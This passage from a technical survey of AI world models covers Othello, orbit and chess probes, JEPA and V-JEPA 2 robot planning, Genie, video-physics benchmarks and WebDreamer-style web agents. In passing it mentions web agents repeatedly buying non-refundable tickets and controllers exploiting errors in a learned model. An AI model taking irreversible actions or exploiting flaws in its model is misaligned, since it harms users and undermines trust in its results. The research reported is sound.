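The only mistake is the prediction for RRL in the last row. The predictions for R and RRL agree in three rows out of four, so R-IB is 0.75. D-IB compares sequences that lead to different positions. R and RR agree in two rows and RRL and RR agree in three, which is five agreements out of eight, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. A perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two positions share a random label half the time. A network that always answered 0 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, so both measures are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

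A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB after learning to predict moves on a line with five positions. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning to predict Othello moves gave the transformer no bias towards using the board and made it worse at telling boards apart.

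Other results in the same paper suggest this is too pessimistic. When the researchers trained the networks to determine whether black or white had more discs, the transformer that had already learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, and one that had not was right 75.4%. The first transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board from predicting moves that R-IB and D-IB did not detect.

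Networks were also more likely to confuse two different Othello boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Like MuZero, which keeps only what matters for reward, these networks seem to keep mainly what their training task requires.

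### Orbits without gravity

The same paper applied the test to planets. Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits from geometrical patterns, but Isaac Newton's laws explained the orbits and also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the laws that explain them.

They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict positions extremely well, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is:

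F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network the correct force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on *r*.

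The search program has to return some formula, and it will return an odd one if the predictions follow no simple law, so the strange formulas do not mean that the network was calculating cosines of cosines. When the researchers gave the true masses and positions to a very simple learning method instead, the search found Newton's law in all five samples, which shows that the procedure could detect the law when it was there.

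A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a network given only the path cannot infer m₂, which it needs to calculate the force. The researchers therefore included the correct force at two points on each test orbit. Because the masses do not change during an orbit, a network that had learned that force falls with the square of distance could have used either point to calculate the force along the rest of the orbit. The researchers also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which noticeably affect each other's paths, but its predictions did not follow Newton's law either.

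Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the test to three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet around a sun, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. In five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor. These models can state Newton's law when asked, so their failure resembles the car wash failures, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it.

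*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* found another kind of inconsistency when models solve mazes. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80% to 86% of small mazes when the prompt listed which squares were connected, but only 16% to 34% when the prompt showed the maze as a grid. A model that converts both descriptions into the same internal map should do about equally well on both if it reads them correctly. The drop could also come from misreading the grid, which would be a fault in perception rather than in the map.

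### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Average accuracy can hide rare failures. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such failures in chess with an opponent designed to find them. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. One illegal move proves that a network is unsound, but a network may still be unsound even if a long search finds none.

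They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, on chess games played by people, by a chess program, or at random. The networks with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. Each network then played Black against an opponent that made only legal moves. On each turn, the opponent chose the move that gave the network's most likely illegal reply the highest probability.

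None of the 24 networks was sound. One network, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this opponent. The figure was 67% against an opponent that moved at random, and 17% when White played the moves the network gave the highest probability. These percentages count games with at least one illegal move, so they are higher than error rates per move. But a network that makes a legal move 99.9% of the time has only a 7% chance of making at least one illegal move in 70, so occasional errors at that rate cannot account for 97%.

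A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more reliable, making an illegal move in just under 40% of games against the same opponent. When games began with random moves that led to unfamiliar positions, the figure rose to 67% after 20 such moves and 86% after 60. Many of the networks also became extremely unreliable once a game lasted longer than any in their training data, although the same rules of chess still apply after 150 moves.

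Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the networks used their internal boards. In one experiment, the opponent chose moves that made a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible, but this was a poor way to cause illegal moves. When networks trained on plenty of data did make illegal moves, only 2% to 19% of those moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. The correct information was therefore mostly present, but the networks made the illegal moves anyway. Training networks to output the board as well as predict moves hardly changed how often they failed.

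Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the networks the board representation has no causal role in choosing a move. This is somewhat stronger than their evidence supports, because their probes read only the last layer. A network may use the board in its middle layers, where the Othello interventions began, and no longer use it by the last. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the changes that would most improve the probe's reading were almost at right angles to those that would most improve the predicted move. But unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always almost at right angles, so this shows at most that the last layer represents the two kinds of information separately. Editing the board representation in the middle layers of these chess networks would be a better test.

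### Small networks, narrow training and human shortcuts

One objection to the negative results is that the networks were small. The networks in the taxi, orbit and chess studies had between 86 million and 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading language models, and each learned from one kind of data. In the chess study, more data reliably made the networks harder to defeat. The results for existing language models are more relevant to current systems, but they come from small experiments on models more than a year old.

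Narrow training can make the task harder or easier. A network trained only on lists of turns has no street names, traffic signs or maps to learn from, all of which are described in a language model's training text, but it can be trained on 91 million walks through one small city. Random walks and random games also gave networks a more coherent picture than sensible routes and expert games did. Ordinary writing is more like the expert games, because people seldom describe driving in circles or trying to wash a car that is somewhere else. A language model's later training may make up for some of this, since reinforcement learning exposes the model to the results of its own mistakes.

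Critics may also be holding networks to a standard that people would fail. Many people drive to work every day but could not draw an accurate map of the route, and people who know Newton's law do not always notice when it applies. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that psychologists often attribute human errors to lapses of memory or attention rather than a lack of competence, and suggests that some of a language model's errors may deserve the same treatment. This explanation needs independent evidence, or it could excuse any failure. There is some evidence for the chess networks, because the probes found a correct representation of the board in most cases where a network made an illegal move. There is no comparable evidence for the taxi networks, whose directions implied an impossible street map.

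Mitchell agrees that people probably use a mixture of abstract models and rules of thumb, but she suspects that their mixture differs from a large network's because human memory is so limited. People cannot store a separate rule for every part of the board, so they have to find general ones. A large network can store an enormous number of special cases, which leaves it with less need for general rules. She suggests that machines may have to work under similar limits before they learn to generalise as people do.

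## From 2022: learning how the physical world behaves from video

A network that learns from video receives far more detail than one that learns from lists of moves, and most of it has no bearing on what happens next. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed letting the network ignore what it cannot predict. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine that would learn largely by watching, and would then use what it had learned to plan. The design has six modules:

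- Perception estimates the present state of the world from the senses.
- The world model fills in what the senses miss and predicts where a sequence of actions would lead.
- The cost module gives each predicted state a number, with lower numbers for better states. Designers fix one part of it in advance, much as evolution fixed hunger and pain. Another part, the critic, learns to predict later costs.
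- The actor looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

If a robot had to carry a glass to the sink, the actor would propose a movement, the world model would predict where the glass would end up, and the cost module would penalise a fall. All the modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate which small change to the movement would lower the cost most, instead of trying movements at random. LeCun later proposed adding fixed costs, which he calls guardrails, for unsafe outcomes. The 2022 paper reported no experiments.

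### Why LeCun thinks text is not enough

In 2024, LeCun argued against text-only training by comparing the data a large language model learns from with what a young child sees. He estimated that the model learns from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person some 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes per second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, or some 50 times as much. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026.

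The calculation is weaker than it looks, because bytes do not measure knowledge. In a quiet kitchen, one second of visual data is nearly identical to the next. Children blind from birth receive none of this data and still acquire common sense, so its quantity can't be what matters. A better argument is that video shows details people rarely write down. They write that a glass fell off a table, but almost never how far it slid first or how it turned in the air. The poor results that Xu and colleagues found for knowledge of bodily movement support this argument too.

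### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

The obvious way to learn from video is to predict the next frame pixel by pixel. Suppose a glass is equally likely to roll left or right. A network that minimises the squared error of each pixel does best by predicting the average of the two futures, which is a pair of half-transparent glasses. Modern video generators avoid this blur by sampling one possible future at a time, but they still have to draw everything in it, including details that nobody could predict and no plan depends on. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of every blade of grass in a field.

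LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns what the network can see, *x*, into a list of numbers called a representation. A second encoder does the same for the part it has to predict, *y*. A predictor P then tries to get from the first representation to the second, and training reduces the error:

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖

The network never has to generate *y*, so if the pattern of splashes from a spilled glass is unpredictable, the encoder can lower the error by leaving the splashes out of the representation and keeping the fact that the water spilled.

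But the encoder can lower the error further by leaving out everything about the video. If E gives the same output for every video and P always gives that output, the error is zero, but the network has learned nothing, since a whole glass and a broken one have the same representation. Researchers call this collapse. An encoder that keeps any useful but imperfectly predictable fact will have a larger error than a collapsed one, so something other than the prediction error has to prevent collapse.

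One method compares unrelated videos as well as related ones, and penalises the network for giving them similar representations. This needs many comparisons. V-JEPA 2, Meta's 2025 system, instead uses two copies of the encoder. Training changes the first copy to reduce the error, but may not touch the second, which produces the targets. The second copy follows slowly, as a moving average of the first:

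θ̄ ← m θ̄ + (1 − m) θ

Here θ stands for the first encoder's adjustable numbers, θ̄ for the second's, and *m* is slightly below 1. The network can no longer reduce its error by moving the target towards the prediction. But a collapsed network would still have zero error, so the method depends on training never reaching that state.

A newer method adds a term that makes collapse costly. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains its encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels, with a loss that *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for such research, sets out as:

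L = average of ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · SIGReg(z)

The first term is the error between predicted and actual representations. The second, SIGReg, measures how far the representations are from a standard bell-shaped distribution by projecting them onto many random directions and checking the spread along each. A collapsed encoder maps every video to the same point, which has no spread in any direction, so SIGReg penalizes it heavily. λ sets the balance between the two terms. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* describes the earlier methods as notoriously fragile and presents LeWorldModel as a possible remedy.

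SIGReg keeps representations apart, but it does not ensure that they contain the facts a robot will need. The encoder tends to keep whatever is predictable, so it may discard important facts that are hard to predict. Dreamer's designers found that their agent learned mostly from having to reconstruct the picture, so dropping reconstruction saves computation but may also make the agent learn less.

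### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

Researchers trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. In the first, they hid patches of video clips and trained the network to predict the representations of the missing patches from the rest. They used 22 million unlabelled videos, totalling more than a million hours, and an encoder with about a billion parameters.

This stage taught the network something about what people do next. Given footage of someone cooking, a classifier trained on V-JEPA 2's representations predicted which of 3,568 possible actions would begin one second later. The right action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. In one failure, it predicted that the cook would put down a package of spices, but the package held tea. Its accuracy fell when it predicted further ahead.

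Because watching video does not teach a network what its own actions do, Assran and colleagues used the second stage to train a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts. Each action was seven numbers giving the change in the position, angle and grip of the robot's hand. They froze the encoder, which ruled out collapse at this stage because the predictor's targets could not change.

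To use the model, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The robot then repeats a search called the cross-entropy method:

1. Sample 800 candidate actions at random.
2. Use the model to predict the representation that each would lead to.
3. Keep the candidates whose predictions are closest to the representation of the goal picture.
4. Sample 800 new candidates from around the ones it kept, and repeat, ten rounds in all.
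5. Carry out the resulting action, take a new picture and start again.

The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arms grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate people's control of robots, succeeded at the same pick-and-place tasks in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box, although it had learned from far more robot data.

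V-JEPA 2-AC also did better than Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company Nvidia, which the researchers had trained further on the same kind of robot recordings. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action, even with only 80 candidates per round, because it had to generate video for each one. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates. In this comparison Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC completed 80% with the cup and 50% with the box. Both succeeded at grasping the box 20% of the time. Because Cosmos evaluated so few candidates, the result mainly shows that planning takes less computation when a model predicts representations, and doesn't show that Cosmos had learned less about the objects.

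People also did much of the planning. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination, and the robot switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, both models planned only one action ahead. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand, because the model had to infer from the image which way was left for the robot.

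### Bigger models and longer plans

Later work has tried to remove the intermediate pictures. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) first improved the encoder. The new version learns from the visible patches as well as the hidden ones, so each part of a representation has to describe its own place in the scene (TechTalks, *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward*, 2026). Mur-Labadia and colleagues report that this raised grasping success on real robots by 20 percentage points.

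Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept that encoder fixed and trained predictors of different sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion adjustable numbers. Their data came from 12 types of robot and included 15,022 hours of video, some of it simulated or from several cameras filming the same action. They wanted to know whether the error would fall predictably as they spent more on training. It followed this law:

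L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and E is the error that would remain however large C became. The researchers fitted the other constants to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and the law closely predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. With their constants for real-robot video, the error falls from roughly 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations to 0.23 at 10²². Another tenfold increase would reduce it by only about 0.01. Zholus and colleagues therefore describe the models as close to saturation with the present data and training method.

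In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a regular order as training grew. Models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ training operations, and do so without dropping an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. They needed between 10²¹ and 10²² to get around an appliance that blocked the direct path. No model could push an object towards a target until around 10²². In that task the arm begins and ends in the same position, so the goal picture differs from the starting one only in where the object is, and a model has to represent that pushing moves the object.

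More computation was not enough for the longer tasks. At first, the researchers trained each model on its own predictions for only two steps in a row, and small models often beat large ones at getting around the appliance. Training on ten steps gave the large models the advantage again and lowered the estimate of E.

On a real robot, the researchers gave a single picture of the final result and no intermediate ones. They also tested two models that take written instructions, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅:

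| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The 27% is the fairest measure so far of how well this approach works when nobody breaks the task into stages. The models that follow text did best on the hardest task, perhaps because their robot training was mostly picking things up and putting them down, and verbs like "lift" were rare in it. They failed to lift an object they could pick up and place elsewhere, which is the kind of mistake critics have in mind. This failure also shows how much a score can depend on how the goal is stated.

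LeCun's 2022 paper proposed another way to plan further ahead, a stack of JEPAs working at different time scales. Zhang, Terver and colleagues built one in *H-JEPA* (2026). Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. The top level plans a coarse route to the goal, and the first predicted state on that route becomes the goal for the next level down. This repeats until the lowest level chooses actual movements.

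They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A three-level model reached the goal in 73% of trials, compared with 18% for a single-level model, and used less computation. The gain depended on both planning level by level and giving each level its own representation. When the researchers scored plans with the top level's representation but searched for movements all at once, the three-level model succeeded in 22% of trials. When they kept the levels but made them share one representation, it succeeded about half as often as the full version. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%.

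The higher levels lost track of the robot's legs but still represented its position, which is all that planning a route through a maze requires. In another simulation, the higher levels also largely dropped a coloured dot that wandered around and occasionally jumped to a random place. This was harmless because the dot was irrelevant to the task. A cat in a kitchen is about as unpredictable, but a robot carrying a tray of glasses should take it into account when planning a route. The lower levels would still represent the cat, but only for planning the next few movements.

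Zhang and colleagues used recordings of real robots only for offline tests, so the 73% result comes from simulation. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) speeds up planning with such models by training a network to propose the actions directly. It keeps the proposals close to demonstrated behaviour so that plans are less likely to exploit errors in the model, as the controllers in the Doom experiment did.

*H-JEPA* lists all five of its authors as affiliated with Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, LeCun's company in Paris. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* dates the company's launch to January 2026, and IBM puts its funding at $1.03 billion. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) lists several other papers by AMI researchers from the same month, including one on why JEPA models can lose track of unstable movements and one on predicting financial markets. The newsletter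 also treats *RoboJEPA* as AMI's work, but the paper credits Meta's research laboratory and its university partners. AMI had no product to show by September, when its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

### Worlds that someone can walk through

Other laboratories built models that still generate images. Google DeepMind's Genie series generates a scene frame by frame while a user moves through it. The first version, from 2024, was trained on videos of games with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. A separate network compressed the change from each frame to the next into one of eight codes, and the generator learned to predict the next frame from the past frames and the code. The codes ended up working like buttons for moving left, right or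 up.

Genie 3, from August 2025, ran at 24 frames per second and let the user type in events, such as a change in the weather. DeepMind said that the model's worlds stayed largely consistent for a few minutes and that its visual memory went back about one minute. A user who saw a broken glass on the kitchen floor, left the room and came back three minutes later might therefore find the glass whole or missing. The structured record that Marcus asks for would avoid this problem, because the entry for the glass would stay the same until something happened to it.

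DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026 and gave access only to selected testers (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). It adds sound and talking characters. Gemini, Google's language model, works in the background to keep the scene consistent (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs*). A company with one of the best video generators is therefore using a language model to help maintain a coherent world, which fits poorly with the view that language models have nothing to contribute to world models. Long sessions still produce visible errors, and Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*).

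*Atlas* (2026), from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, describes a system in which every input picture has a location and a viewing angle, and the user specifies where the camera should go next. Atlas can generate up to a minute of high-resolution video and can also output the scene as a three-dimensional model. World Labs acknowledges that when Atlas produced an aerial view from one ground-level photograph of a garden, the garden was accurate but the surroundings were invented. With two more photographs, of a cottage and the main house, the whole scene was accurate.

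Moving a camera is an action, but a limited one, so a convincing tour is little evidence of a good transition function for objects.

### Does good video mean good physics?

In "How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?" (2024), Bingyi Kang and others tested whether video generators learn physical laws. They trained models from scratch on simulated videos of balls that rolled, collided or flew through the air under exact laws. When the balls' speeds and sizes were within the training range, the generated motion was almost perfect. Outside that range the errors were many times larger, and neither bigger models nor more data fixed this.

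In a variation, the researchers trained a video generator only on fast balls, moving in either direction, and then showed it the first few frames of a slow ball rolling to the right. Sometimes the ball turned round and rolled left. The generator seemed to be continuing the most similar video it had seen instead of applying a rule that moving objects keep their speed and direction. When a test object differed from the training examples in several ways, the generator gave priority to matching colour, then size, then speed, then shape.

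The models handled new combinations of familiar objects better. In scenes with several kinds of object, raising the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60 cut the share of physically abnormal videos from 67% to 10%. This is relevant to commercial generators because most everyday events are new combinations of familiar things, and few involve speeds that have never been filmed. The models were small and were trained only on videos of balls and blocks, so their failures outside the training range may not carry over to systems trained on millions of hours of real footage.

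Physics-IQ, a test published in January 2025 by Saman Motamed and others, compared the output of video generators, including commercial ones, with real footage. The researchers filmed 66 short experiments with solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnets, recording each twice from three angles. Each generator was given the beginning of a video and had to produce the next five seconds. The score measured how closely the result matched the real footage in where, when and how much things moved, with 100% meaning that it matched the first recording as well as the second recording did. The best system, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora scored 10%, even though its videos were the hardest for an AI judge to tell from real ones. In April 2025 the company Sand AI reported 56% for its generator MAGI-1. Both MAGI-1 and VideoPoet got these scores when given several seconds of video rather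 than a single image.

The scale is strict, because a generator loses points if a ball bounces to a slightly different but possible place. The second recording allows for some of this variation. Even so, Sora's result clearly shows that a video can look realistic while its motion is incorrect.

Thaddäus Wiedemer and others reached a more optimistic conclusion in "Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners" (September 2025). They gave Google's Veo 3 an image and a written instruction for tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, such as outlining objects, simulating how things float or fall, and moving a marker through a maze. On 5-by-5 mazes, it produced at least one correct solution in ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Allowing ten attempts makes the test lenient, since a system with a one-in-seven chance on each independent attempt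 would also reach about 78%. Veo also uses a language model to rewrite its instructions, and that model may have solved some of the puzzles, such as sudoku. The improvement over Veo 2 is still striking, and a system that only replayed familiar clips would not be expected to keep the marker from crossing the maze's walls.

WM-ABench, from June 2025, tested a different kind of system, vision-language models, which take images and answer in text. Qiyue Gao and others used simulators to test 15 of them on 23 separate abilities, from recognising motion to predicting the result of an action. Almost all the models performed close to chance at telling one path of motion from another, and some tended to rate blue objects as faster than green ones, a very simple heuristic. But the models are well over a year old, and difficulty perceiving motion would lower their prediction scores even if they had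 learned how objects behave.

### Language models in control of robots

*Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (July 2025) said that language models' weak grasp of the physical world was holding back the general use of robots. It cited an earlier benchmark in which leading models coordinated badly, lost track of tasks and failed to recover from errors.

Benchmarks now test the claim directly. One from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) has general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks.

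Anthropic's experiments connecting language models to robots in several ways support a narrower version of the claim. The type of connection largely determined the result. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they could complete real tasks of moving around and handling objects when they supervised a separately trained controller. In that role, newer models were much better than older ones at changing their approach when something went wrong. No model could control a humanoid without such a controller.

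Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes one model that reasons about the task and writes a plan, and a second that turns each instruction into movements. The second, a vision-language-action model, learned from robot data as well as images and text. DeepMind says the series can automate chores with hundreds of steps. But The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that, by DeepMind's own figures, the robots are still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

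Anthropic's results count against LeCun's view that language models are a dead end, at least for machines that act, since a language model can already usefully supervise a controller. The results fit his argument about data better, because the models mostly failed at moving the joints, which people seldom describe in writing.

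## From 2023: language and code used as world models

A language model that supervises a robot has to keep track of where things are and what each instruction will change. In his June 2025 essay, Marcus argued that language models do this badly because they lack the persistent, stable and updatable records that ordinary software keeps, such as a customer database or a video game's list of the player's items. He doubts a function that only predicts the next state will be enough for human-level AI, although he grants that this depends on what counts as a state.

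His main example is chess. Alan Turing's chess program of 1949 already kept such a record of the board. A language model can play the opening from memory because so many games begin the same way, but by the middle of a game the position is usually new. ChatGPT correctly told Marcus that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game a reader sent him. OpenAI's o3 tried to capture a knight with a pawn that was shielding its own king from check. Marcus gives the same explanation for other errors, such as ChatGPT's statement that the American comedian Harry Shearer is British. Its training data presumably included many pages that give Shearer's birthplace as Los Angeles, but the model had no single entry to consult.

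### Illegal chess moves in 2026

Later models have continued to make illegal moves in chess. In the August 2025 blog post *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher forced GPT-5 into an illegal move in four turns. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), a blog post with a summary written by Claude, reports July 2026 results from a test called ChessBench. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move, and weaker models from the leading companies lost up to about a third of theirs this way. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the current rate may be lower.

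It is harder to say how well the models play when their moves are legal. ChessBench gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an Elo rating of 1149, on a scale where grandmasters start at about 2500. Another leaderboard, listed in Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), gives it 1869. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in *ChessArena*. None beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

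Illegal moves don't prove that the models lack a record of the board. When the testers gave Claude Opus a list of the legal moves, the legal share of its moves rose from 8% to 73%. But the list removed the need to work out the legal moves as well as the need to remember the board. Choosing from a list doesn't require a board, so the 27% of moves that were still illegal must have some other cause. Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks also made illegal moves when a correct board was mostly present in their activations.

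### Asking a language model what would happen

A language model can serve as its own transition function. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning, which uses a single language model both to propose actions and to describe the state each action would lead to. In a block-stacking puzzle, for instance, the state is a description of which block is on which. A tree search similar to MuZero's then explores the most promising sequences of actions.

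*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) gives the formula for scoring each step:

r = r₁^α · r₂^(1−α)

One part measures the probability the language model assigns to the action, and the other measures progress on the task. With α at 0.5, an action that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets 0.3, while an action that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5. An action therefore can't score well just because it is the usual thing to do. However, the search happens entirely in the model's own text, so nothing corrects a wrong prediction.

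Websites are a more practical use for this kind of planning because some actions on them are irreversible. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Web Agents with World Models*, mention agents that repeatedly buy a non-refundable flight ticket. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a system called WebDreamer that imagines the result of each click before making one. In one example, an agent looking for a disk on a shopping site goes through these steps:

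1. Propose: GPT-4o suggests several actions and discards the irrelevant ones. This leaves clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box.
2. Simulate: for each action, GPT-4o writes a short description of how the page would change. It then imagines a second action and its result.
3. Score: GPT-4o rates each imagined sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The system averages several ratings, so three of "complete" and two of "on track" would give 0.8.
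4. Act: "Electronics" has the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it, looks at the real page and starts again.

WebDreamer succeeded on 37% of 100 tasks on real websites, compared with 26% for an agent that acted without simulating. On another set of 104 tasks, the rates were 25.0% and 20.2%, a difference of only five tasks. On 233 tasks on copies of websites, the rates were 23.6% and 17.6%. A tree search that carried out the actions instead of simulating them reached 26.2% there, but it took an average of 786 seconds per shopping task, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for the agent that did not simulate. The tree search also had to reset the website whenever it backed out of a path, which is impossible in a real shop.

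The benefit depended on the quality of the simulator. When a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, made the predictions, two of the three success rates were slightly lower than without any simulation. Gu and colleagues then trained the model on 3.1 million examples of web actions and their outcomes, which brought its performance close to GPT-4o's. They got their best results by simulating only one action ahead, not two as in the shopping example, so WebDreamer works more as a check on the next click than as a long-range planner.

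In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed*, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and a smaller version in 31 environments. Success depended mostly on whether the model got a few key steps right, and task length was a poor guide to difficulty.

### Five worlds made of text

WebDreamer mostly used a general-purpose model as its simulator. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately a language model can simulate a particular environment when trained to do so. They had GPT-4o play through four text environments tens of thousands of times and kept both its failures and its successes. For a fifth environment, they used an existing collection of 160,000 requests to software tools, with the tools' replies. They then trained small models to predict, from the history so far and the latest action, the environment's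 next reply and whether the task was complete.

| Environment | Content | Best model given three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Consistency over whole tasks | Training runs before gains levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 | About 20,000 |
| SciWorld | Simple laboratory experiments | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 | About 20,000 |
| TextWorld | Text adventure games | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 | About 20,000 |
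| WebShop | A shopping website | 66% | 79.1% | 0.67 | About 70,000 |
| StableToolBench | Replies from software tools | 0% | 48.9% | – | Still improving at 160,000 |

The percentages include only predictions that matched the real reply exactly, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. This is probably part of why GPT-5 scored 13% in SciWorld with no examples and 49% with three. The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld are also partly due to the set-up, in which the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see. If that description put a mug in a closed cabinet, the simulator did not have to guess what the agent would find there, but it still had to keep track of the mug after the agent moved it.

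To test longer simulations, Li and colleagues had agents carry out whole tasks inside the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency figure is the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment. SciWorld's 0.91 is higher than its per-step accuracy might suggest. If errors were independent, a simulator that is right on 98.6% of steps would complete 30 steps without a mistake only about 65% of the time. Many mistakes evidently did not affect the outcome. The figure compares overall success rates, so it does not show that the agents succeeded at the same tasks both times.

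Long simulations broke down on WebShop. GPT-4o succeeded at 29.4% of tasks when it acted directly on the real version of the site, but at only 16.5% when it replayed there the actions it had chosen in the simulator. The main problem was the search results, because general knowledge of shops is not enough to predict which products a particular shop will list. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

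The simulators were also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from those in the training data. After training on 4,000 SciWorld runs by GPT-4o, a simulator had a consistency of only 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on 1,000 runs from each of four agents raised this to 0.81, although consistency for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that a network learned a more coherent map from random walks than from sensible taxi routes.

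The simulators helped agents in three ways:

- Checking purchases. An agent in WebShop cannot undo a purchase, so the researchers had it simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. GPT-4-turbo improved from 17.7% to 33.3% with two checks, but reached only 25.6% when it could make 50. Stronger models gained less, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 going from 61% to 65% at best.
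- Replacing real experience. In SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 simulated successes did as well as one trained on 1,000 real successes.
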